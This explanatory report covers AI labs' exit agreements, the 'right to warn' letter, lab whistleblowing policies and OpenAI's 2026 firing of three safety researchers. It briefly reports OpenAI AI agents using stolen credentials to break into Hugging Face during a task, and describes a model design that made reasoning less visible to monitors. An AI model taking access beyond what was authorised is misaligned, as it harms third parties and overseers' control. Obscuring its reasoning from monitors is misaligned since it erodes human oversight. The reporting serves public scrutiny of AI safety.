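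Nothing suggests that the promise affected Barnes's work. But evaluators are supposed to report bad news about labs, and OpenAI later asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Readers of an evaluator's report would want to know if one of the evaluator's leaders had promised not to disparage the company under review. If Barnes's agreement contained the usual secrecy clause, she could not have told them about the promise.

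Even before the memo, the threat did not silence everyone. Leike followed his two-word announcement with a public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had also resigned, published her own criticisms on 22 May, after Altman had promised that nobody would lose vested equity. Kokotajlo gave a fuller account of his departure on 4 June, when he and other current and former lab employees published their open letter on the right to warn.

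### Would the promise have held up?

There is a good argument that employees who signed were never bound by the non-disparagement clause. Under general principles of contract law, a promise is binding only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration. Something the other side already owes usually doesn't count. For example, a shop that has already been paid for a bicycle can't demand a promise of good reviews before handing it over.

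The wording of OpenAI's release leaves it open to this objection. The only benefit it lists for the employee is keeping her vested units, which it describes as the entire monetary consideration. If those units were already hers, OpenAI gave her nothing in exchange for her silence.

OpenAI could answer that the employee's equity was not fully hers, because she had accepted it on the condition that she would sign a release when she left, and by signing she met that condition. This is a strong argument for the waiver of legal claims. It is weaker for the non-disparagement clause, because the holding company contract required a release of claims about matters up to the day she left, and a lifelong restriction on what she may say afterwards is a different kind of promise. OpenAI might then point to its right to approve the release's "form and substance". The employee could reply that this right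 covers the wording of a release and does not let the company add whatever other terms it wants.

The argument would be weaker for anyone with a mutual agreement, because OpenAI gave them something new in return by promising not to disparage them. It would also be weaker for someone in Aschenbrenner's position, because he had no vested equity and the units OpenAI offered him for signing would have been a real payment.

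This is an argument from general principles, and California law, which governs the release, may complicate it. OpenAI dropped the clause before any publicly known case tested it.

An employee could believe the whole argument and still keep quiet. The engineer with $2 million in units might have a lawyer who thinks there is an 80% chance that an arbitrator would reject the clause. If she speaks, she still has a 20% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $400,000 before legal fees. Few people would pay that much to publish an essay. OpenAI doesn't need to win a case or even start one to keep her quiet, as long as she thinks it might.

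Other terms made it harder for her to find out how weak the non-disparagement clause was. With seven days to sign, she had little time to find a lawyer. The secrecy clause barred her from asking former colleagues whether they had signed or what their lawyers had told them, so each person had to judge the risk alone. Even if an arbitrator struck out the non-disparagement clause, the threat over tender offers would have remained, because OpenAI would still have decided who could sell.

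OpenAI's assurance that it never took back anyone's equity is only a partial defence, because the company would have no reason to cancel any if nearly everyone signed and kept quiet.

### Anthropic's agreements

In summer 2024, a user of the online forum LessWrong wrote, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Some current and former employees replied that they were under no such agreement.

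Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in July. He said Anthropic had never made anyone's vested equity depend on not criticising the company. But he confirmed that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, which pay departing employees extra money, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to believe these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it.

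He also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear on that last point. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, which collects the exchange, includes a reader's objection that "unclear" implied no agreement had plainly required secrecy. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He added that people could now talk about having signed one, regardless of its terms, and that the company would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

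A former employee who is free to say she signed an agreement may still not be free to criticise the company. At Anthropic, McCandlish invited people with concerns about their agreements to email human resources, whereas OpenAI had announced a general release for everyone whose agreement had no mutual clause. A former Anthropic employee who wanted to criticise the company therefore had to contact it first, unless it had already released her.

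The two companies' practices differed most in what employees lost by refusing to sign. At Anthropic they lost severance pay they had not yet earned, while at OpenAI they could lose most of several years' pay. Anthropic's version was also much more likely to be a valid contract, because severance is a new benefit. A company that dismisses someone for good reasons may reasonably want to pay to end the dispute. That could justify a promise not to complain about the dismissal, but it is a poor reason for a permanent ban on criticism and doesn't explain why the promise itself should be secret.

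The secrecy harmed the public similarly in both cases. Anthropic presented itself as the more cautious lab, and people judging that reputation needed to know whether some former employees had accepted money not to criticize it.

### Equity at the labs in 2025 and 2026

The changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 did not reveal what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI ask departing employees to sign. A company that uses standard exit papers may also have a special agreement with a particular person.

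The labs' later changes to vesting also affect how much an employee has to lose. OpenAI cut the wait before a new employee's first equity vests from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. Elon Musk's xAI had similarly shortened its wait that summer.

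This could make dissent easier in some ways and harder in others. A new employee who objects to something can leave at once without forfeiting all her equity, and the company can no longer dismiss her just before her first equity vests and then offer it back in exchange for a signature, as it did with Aschenbrenner. But almost everyone who leaves will now own units, and because the company is private, they need its permission to sell them. Google and Meta have less of this power because their shares are publicly traded, so former employees can sell vested shares without permission.

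In 2026, Anthropic employees still had to wait six months for their first equity to vest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned that September after four months, before any of his had vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried about the dangers of AI in general and feared that pressure to race would lead to corners being cut in future. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

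Coxon's case is quite different from Kokotajlo's, although the headline made them sound alike by describing Coxon as giving up his equity. Coxon left before he had earned the equity and would have lost it whatever he said or signed. Kokotajlo had earned his, and OpenAI threatened to take it away unless he promised not to criticise the company.

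## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and what have the labs granted?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for four commitments. They wanted an end to agreements that forbid criticism about AI risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, freedom to raise them in public, and protection for anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them have failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely dropped non-disparagement clauses, and the main US labs all say they accept anonymous reports. No lab has published a general promise to protect employees who disclose confidential information as a last resort.

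### Who signed

Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either company and wanted to make clear that the letter did not single out OpenAI. But nobody from Meta or xAI signed, nor did anyone then at Anthropic. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

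### The argument

The signatories reason roughly as follows.

1. AI could do serious harm, from deepening inequality and spreading misinformation to a loss of human control that might end in extinction. Labs and governments have acknowledged these risks.
2. Labs have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and their unusual governance structures are not enough to change that.
3. Labs know much that the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the public can't rely on all of them to volunteer it.
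4. Until governments oversee the labs effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that may be ignoring them.
6. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve this, because it focuses on illegal acts and governments don't yet regulate many of the risks.

The letter's claim about confidentiality agreements is too strong, since even OpenAI's old exit papers let people give information to government agencies. But an agency can do little about a danger that breaks no law. California has since passed a law that covers some catastrophic risks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

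If labs have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, as the letter argues, they have the same reasons to break a voluntary promise that exposes them to it. The signatories could answer that a public promise at least gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. Such a promise works better if employees can enforce it in court.

### The four commitments

- On non-disparagement, a company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It would also not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
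- On anonymous reporting, it would provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- On open criticism, it would let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns with any of those bodies or with the public, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
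- On last-resort disclosure, it would not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The wording on equity is broad enough to cover OpenAI's threat to exclude a former employee from tender offers, even though he would have kept his units. The letter also makes no exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI had just left in force. "Verifiably" anonymous presumably means that employees should be able to check for themselves that the company can't identify them.

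### Publishing confidential information as a last resort

Under the commitment on last-resort disclosure, an employee should first raise concerns through her lab's anonymous process, if it has an adequate one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Otherwise, she remains free to take them straight to the public. In either case, the signatories accept that she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

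The letter did not define an adequate process, set a deadline for a reply or name anyone to decide whether the process had failed. It protected trade secrets in its commitment on open criticism but not in this one, so an employee who could explain a danger only by describing a secret training method might claim this commitment's protection.

Kokotajlo's experience shows how hard it can be to tell when a process has failed. In a New York Times article that Zvi quotes, he said he had told Sam Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more time and money into guarding against AI's risks. He said Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo could call that a failure, while Altman could say he had listened and then set different priorities. OpenAI's current policy is to ask staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well meant, well reasoned and properly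 debated. OpenAI tells them that if it was, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

European whistleblower law is more precise than the letter about when someone may go public. According to OpenAI's summary, the law sets a time limit for acting on an earlier report, and it may also protect someone who reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The letter would have been easier to defend if it had included similar tests.

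### Objections and replies

In a reply to the signatories, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that most professions that manage risk end up protecting whistleblowers, but he called the letter a serious error, mainly because of its requests about confidential information.

His first worry was that disclosures from a frontier lab can be dangerous even when the motive is good. This is plainly true of model weights or instructions for an attack, and much less true of the fact that a model failed a safety test. The signatories' rule against unnecessary disclosure fits that difference, but it depends on employees knowing which details would help an attacker. An independent organisation could advise them, which is a good reason to set up the anonymous process before anyone needs it.

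Achiam also argued that the policy would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, which he called "obviously crazy". This overstates what the signatories asked for, since they wanted employees to try an adequate process first. But he was right that the letter leaves employees to judge whether that condition is met, and even a small error rate matters in a large company. If 1,000 people know a secret and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that the public must know it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will publish it.

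Finally, he feared for trust inside the labs. Staff had long been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, he wrote, with the support of lab leaders and provided only that they did not share confidential information. Managers who expect leaks may stop sharing information with safety researchers. Zvi also worries that companies may not want to hire people who threaten to disclose secrets. He doubts that confidentiality was ever the only limit on what staff could say, and OpenAI's old exit agreements support his doubt.

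Achiam would have preferred the letter to ask only for protection for employees who discuss risk without revealing confidential material. That would do little for an employee whose concern rests on an unpublished test result, because she could say that she was worried but could not explain why.

Several signatories defended the letter in public. Kokotajlo wrote that silencing researchers and making them fear retaliation is dangerous when they are among the few people able to warn the public. Nanda argued that any lab trying to build AGI must prove that it deserves public trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle is a key first step. In a post quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, Hilton credited OpenAI for dropping its non-disparagement terms but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".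 In these statements, none of them said what should happen when an employee's warning is sincere but wrong.

Zvi found the other three requests uncontroversial, though he expected labs to struggle with a culture of open criticism. He leaned towards keeping the ban on disclosing confidential information, even as a last resort. Someone facing an extreme danger would break the rule and accept the consequences, and others could decide afterwards whether to be lenient. This would discourage frivolous leaks, but the public would have to rely on people willing to lose their careers.

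The companies made no commitments at the time. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said the company would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Google declined to comment.

### Which labs publish their reporting rules

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, which is three pages long. AIWI then began pressing the other labs to do the same. Its open call, *AI Companies*, argues that employees can't trust rules they have never seen and that describing reporting channels gives away no trade secrets. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish their policies. AIWI's list of the call's supporters includes Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

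AIWI rates how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, without judging how good the systems are. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its full policy and Level 2 by also publishing results, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. As of June 2026, only OpenAI had reached Level 1 and no company had reached Level 2.

Anthropic has published rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. AIWI does not count these rules as a complete whistleblowing policy, because separate, unpublished rules cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but Google DeepMind has published no whistleblowing policy. Meta summarises its policy in a public code and keeps the full text internal. xAI has published no policy, though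 it says its employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

### Non-disparagement

OpenAI has mostly met this request. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it said that none of its employment, separation or settlement agreements contains a non-disparagement clause, except where it and the employee agreed to a mutual one. The exception from May 2024 was thus still in place two years later. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced the non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

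Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked labs whether their agreements contained confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Google DeepMind answered that it had clauses that limit only public disclosure. Because the question combined the two kinds of clause, it is unclear from the answer whether the company forbids criticism.

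Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, who signed it when she left and later wrote a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her lawyer says that he can't promote it either. The letter's signatories asked only for freedom to make risk-related criticism, so a general memoir may fall outside their request. But Meta employees thinking of speaking out about AI now know that the company will enforce such agreements.

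### Anonymous reporting

OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line meets part of this request. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify users, and that its staff can exchange messages with them while they stay anonymous. Users have to take its word for this, so the process isn't verifiable. Employees can report directly to regulators, but they can't make the compliance team pass a concern to the board. OpenAI's policy also provides no route to an independent safety organisation. The signatories wanted every channel open to former employees, but the policy explicitly covers them only in its appendix for the European Union.

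AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reviews the 13-page version of the policy that OpenAI issued in January 2026. AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI had made on the first version, though OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived. AIWI praised the new deadlines. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets these deadlines only in its procedure for misconduct. If someone anonymously reports a dangerous model, OpenAI promises that the compliance team will tell them when its review is over.

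AIWI also found no right of appeal and no clear statement that employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. Under at-will employment, the ban may protect employees no more than the law already does.

Anthropic's published channel is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report these anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and in February 2026 the company added an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. What employees can report therefore depends on what Anthropic has promised in the policy. The policy now separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. If it ignores one of those recommendations, an employee may have no breach to report, even if she thinks the decision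 is dangerous. Anthropic says its unpublished whistleblowing policy covers violations of law, company policies and its standards more broadly.

Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was still developing a process for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. At least two of these recipients may have made the decision being reported. xAI said in 2025 that it accepted anonymous reports, but it specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, which leaves out many of the dangers that prompted the letter.

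The signatories agreed that employees should use a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. AIWI warns that raising a concern internally can itself be risky, citing research by Kohn and colleagues that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most whistleblowers report internally first. About three-quarters of those who had won SEC whistleblower awards by 2021 had first tried to resolve the problem within their organisation.

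### Open criticism

OpenAI says in its policy that it expects, values and protects good-faith internal disagreement. It encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions before using a formal channel. This is sensible, because colleagues can often fix a problem faster than a compliance officer can. But the letter's signatories also asked for freedom to raise concerns with the public, and OpenAI does not promise this in the policy.

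Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice. AIWI interviewed current and former lab employees and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people took part, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

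An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal, saying the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions.

### Confidential information

OpenAI has come close to refusing the letter's request on last-resort disclosure. It treats any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to the media as misconduct. When it published its revised policy, it kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, citing its technology's "implications for U.S. national security". National security is a good reason to protect weights and training methods, but a weaker one to forbid an employee to tell the public about a cancelled safety test.

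The labs described broader protections in the 2025 survey. The institute asked whether their policies protected employees who go to outsiders, "e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups", when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the most protective answer, "Full". But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. An employee who relied on the survey answer and spoke to a journalist could lose her job under the published policy. xAI chose "Limited" and said it protected only reports to a competent regulator.

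The five labs have not agreed to the signatories' standard. Under that standard, their employees could probably still go public immediately, because none of the labs has published a process that fully meets the signatories' description.

### The AI Safety Index

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. Several criteria closely match what the letter's signatories asked for.

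| Point scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy is easy for covered people to find | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Agreements can't prevent safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way messages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
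| Right to appeal against the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average, all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The small gaps between the top three mean little. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting seems inconsistent with its policy, which describes that feature. Full marks on that point would raise its average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's 10 for protecting disclosure to the media rests on its survey answer to the institute, since it has published no policy that employees or outsiders could check. Anthropic gave the same answer in 2025 and received a zero.

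A panel of seven experts separately graded the companies on governance and accountability, considering their corporate structure and record with dissenters as well as their policies. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn. Its judges are not neutral about the letter, since Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, endorsed it and the institute supports AIWI's campaign.

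The zeros for measuring how well the systems work are the easiest result to confirm, because no lab publishes such figures. An employee deciding whether to use a hotline can't find out how many people have used it, how often the company acted on their reports or how many of those people still work there. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

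## Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers in autumn 2026?

OpenAI says it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because they broke its rules on handling sensitive information more than once. It has not publicly identified the rules or the information. The three deny giving away company secrets and say OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected them of describing its model designs to an outside researcher and dismissed them after inspecting their personal phones.

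### A break-in, an outside investigation and a press leak

The firings followed a break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026. ABC News reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) takes its account of this exchange from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times.

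OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the hack. METR published the findings on 26 August. They showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The investigators called their work "brief", and many safety researchers wanted evaluators to have fuller access. Sam Altman promised this on 12 September.

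Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing in July, including 394 from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

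Balesni and Wang had both worked for organisations that test other people's models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Before joining OpenAI, all three had also helped start a cross-industry paper arguing that researchers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why this monitoring had become harder with the Astra models, while Balesni tried to get several companies to commit to keeping it possible.

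The Information's article of 1 September described a technique in Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Korbak and Balesni worked on the problem the article described, were worried about it, and had regular contact with outsiders as part of their jobs. This made them obvious people to question about the leak, but it is not evidence that they spoke to a reporter.

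### The phone inspections

OpenAI treated the Astra article as a possible leak of design details and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal's later reporting. That September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

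The team found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The chats used disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time. OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its internal model designs. They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt has also denied the allegation. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a week after the meetings.

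It is unclear how many of the three had been writing to Greenblatt. Free Press Journal says "some of them" had, while Constantin's wording suggests all three. The difference matters most for Wang because OpenAI's stated reason for firing her, by her account, did not involve anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's security team reportedly asked to see the phones rather than demanding them, but an employee who can be fired at any time may not feel free to refuse. A personal phone can hold messages to a lawyer, a doctor or a regulator. Neither account says whether anyone objected, whether the team looked beyond Signal, or whether it copied anything.

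Disappearing messages show very little about what the chats contained. Either person in a Signal chat can switch the setting on for both, and many people who care about privacy use it routinely. But the setting leaves an employer with no record of what its staff told an outsider about sensitive work. OpenAI could reasonably require staff to keep such conversations on company systems, and breaking that rule would be a real violation even if the messages were harmless. OpenAI has not said whether it had such a rule. In its first statement, it accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures", which could describe how they communicated as well as what they disclosed.

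Greenblatt's job complicates the accusation further, because OpenAI had given Redwood access to its records of the Hugging Face hack, so contact between Redwood's staff and OpenAI's investigators was to be expected. That access would not automatically have covered Astra's design. To tell whether anyone shared too much, an outsider would need to know what the two groups discussed and what OpenAI had cleared Redwood to hear.

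OpenAI had another reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers had anything to do with this.

### When the firings took place

Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October, but they probably happened a little earlier, between 28 and 30 September.

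On Thursday 8 October, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company used the same phrase the next day. That points to the week beginning Monday 28 September. The firings can't have been later than Thursday 1 October, when The Wall Street Journal published its first report. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) included OpenAI's comment by 2:04 p.m. Eastern time that day, just after 11 a.m. in San Francisco. If OpenAI had fired them on 1 October, there would have been only a few hours that morning for it to dismiss all three and for the Journal to find out and publish.

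The phone inspections would have taken place a week before those dates, around 21 to 23 September. That is less than two weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

### What OpenAI told them

Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason.

Korbak says he was called to a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. In an X post that Forlini quotes, he wrote that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He says nobody told him which of his conversations with METR was the problem.

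Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email.

The Journal's first story named neither the researchers nor the outside organisation involved. The Journal later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents. The three say they did not give the story to the press, which would mean someone else leaked the news that OpenAI had fired them for mishandling information.

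### The allegations one by one

OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers as a group. The more specific allegations come from the Journal's reporting, rumours inside the company and what the researchers say they heard when OpenAI fired them.

| Allegation | OpenAI's position | The researchers' reply | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Told him this orally, he says, but has not publicly linked the firings to METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | Which communications OpenAI objected to |
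| Balesni shared sensitive material | Told him he spoke too much to safety organisations, he says | He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed | What he shared, with whom, and who approved it |
| They described model designs to Greenblatt | Suspected this, according to the Journal | They gave no confidential information to outsiders | What the vanished messages contained |
| Wang accessed an executive's email | Gave this as the reason for firing her, she says | She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether OpenAI's records match her account |
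| They leaked the Astra story | Investigated the leak but has not publicly named a source | They were not the source and don't know who was | Who the source was |
| They shared a board-level memo | Never raised it with them, they say | The rumour rests on a mistaken assumption | Which memo it was and who received it |

OpenAI told journalists that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was at least part of the case. The evaluation group METR declined to comment to NPR.

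The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues say the policies were still unfinished. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no settled procedure for an evaluator it had invited in. For example, an evaluator might ask whether it can trust the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer models as much as that of the agents it is investigating. To answer honestly, an employee might have to describe a secret design. The general rule would forbid this, but an employee whose job is to help the evaluator might think he was allowed to answer.

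Balesni says he coordinated his work on monitoring commitments with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. Those people could confirm or deny this, but an executive who supported the project did not necessarily approve every document he sent. Like Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2023, he says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, but OpenAI may have disagreed with him about what was safe to leave in.

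Wang's account is the most detailed and probably the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but by her account IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. She says her email program mixed the two inboxes without showing whom each message was for, and that after opening the sensitive email, she told the executive and again asked IT to remove her access.

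IT requests and email logs should show whether this is true. If it is, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident that IT could have prevented and that Wang reported at once. OpenAI may have found that she opened other messages, but it has not said so. In its first statement to the Journal, OpenAI did accuse the group of breaking rules on "accessing" as well as handling sensitive information, which fits the allegation against Wang better than those against her colleagues.

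The three researchers argue that they had no reason to leak the Astra story, because the leak undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Publicity could plausibly damage such private talks by making companies defensive. But it could also put pressure on OpenAI to drop the design, so someone who shared their worries might have seen some benefit in leaking the story. Their argument makes the accusation less likely to be true but doesn't rule it out.

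The allegation about the board memo is known only because the three researchers mentioned it in their letter. They say OpenAI never asked them about it. They call it "a mistaken assumption", which could mean either that they deny sharing the memo or that they think someone has misunderstood what it was.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to give the public more detail. Describing the information could reveal it, and accusing named people of specific acts could lead to a lawsuit. These are weaker reasons for not telling the researchers themselves. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three privately with any specific concerns, and predicted it would not, because "our firing was pretextual".

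### Was their safety work the real reason?

All three researchers had posted on X in September, either calling on labs to slow down or drawing attention to safety problems, according to a CNBC story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The Journal reports that they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its systems open to monitoring and outside scrutiny. Balesni says they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

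Their opinions alone can't easily explain why OpenAI chose these three, since hundreds of colleagues had signed the petition on pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile and getting worse. Korbak and Balesni stood out more for how closely they worked with outsiders. OpenAI may therefore be telling the truth when it says it did not fire them for raising concerns, but it may still have fired the two over contacts that were part of their safety work.

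This explanation fits Wang's dismissal less well. OpenAI dismissed her in the same week as the other two, but she does not say it accused her of talking to outsiders. The company may have found an unrelated problem with her email access while looking for the source of the Astra story. It may also have seen the three as a group because they knew each other well and wanted the same changes. Wang suspects something worse, saying that OpenAI had pushed out others "under suspicious circumstances" before them, and has urged its employees to take a stand.

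The most plausible reading of the public evidence is that OpenAI searched for a leaker, did not publicly identify one, and fired the three researchers over other things it found or suspected during the search. By his account, Aschenbrenner's firing followed a similar course. But this reading relies heavily on secondhand summaries of the Journal's anonymous sources, and OpenAI could have stronger evidence that it has not published. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account.

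### The researchers' recommendations and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They defended their conduct and made three recommendations.

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company. The researchers feared that it would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.
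2. OpenAI should preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models. For as long as safety depends on that ability, it and other leading companies should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
3. OpenAI should keep supporting open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said it agreed. On 7 October, the day before the letter became public, an unnamed research leader had sent staff a memo that praised the three researchers' work and "strongly" supported their recommendations. The letter refers to an email thread, so the company had probably received it privately before the researchers posted it. The research leader told staff that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

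OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated its policies, and called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) and other outlets reported. It also said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns, the company did not answer directly.

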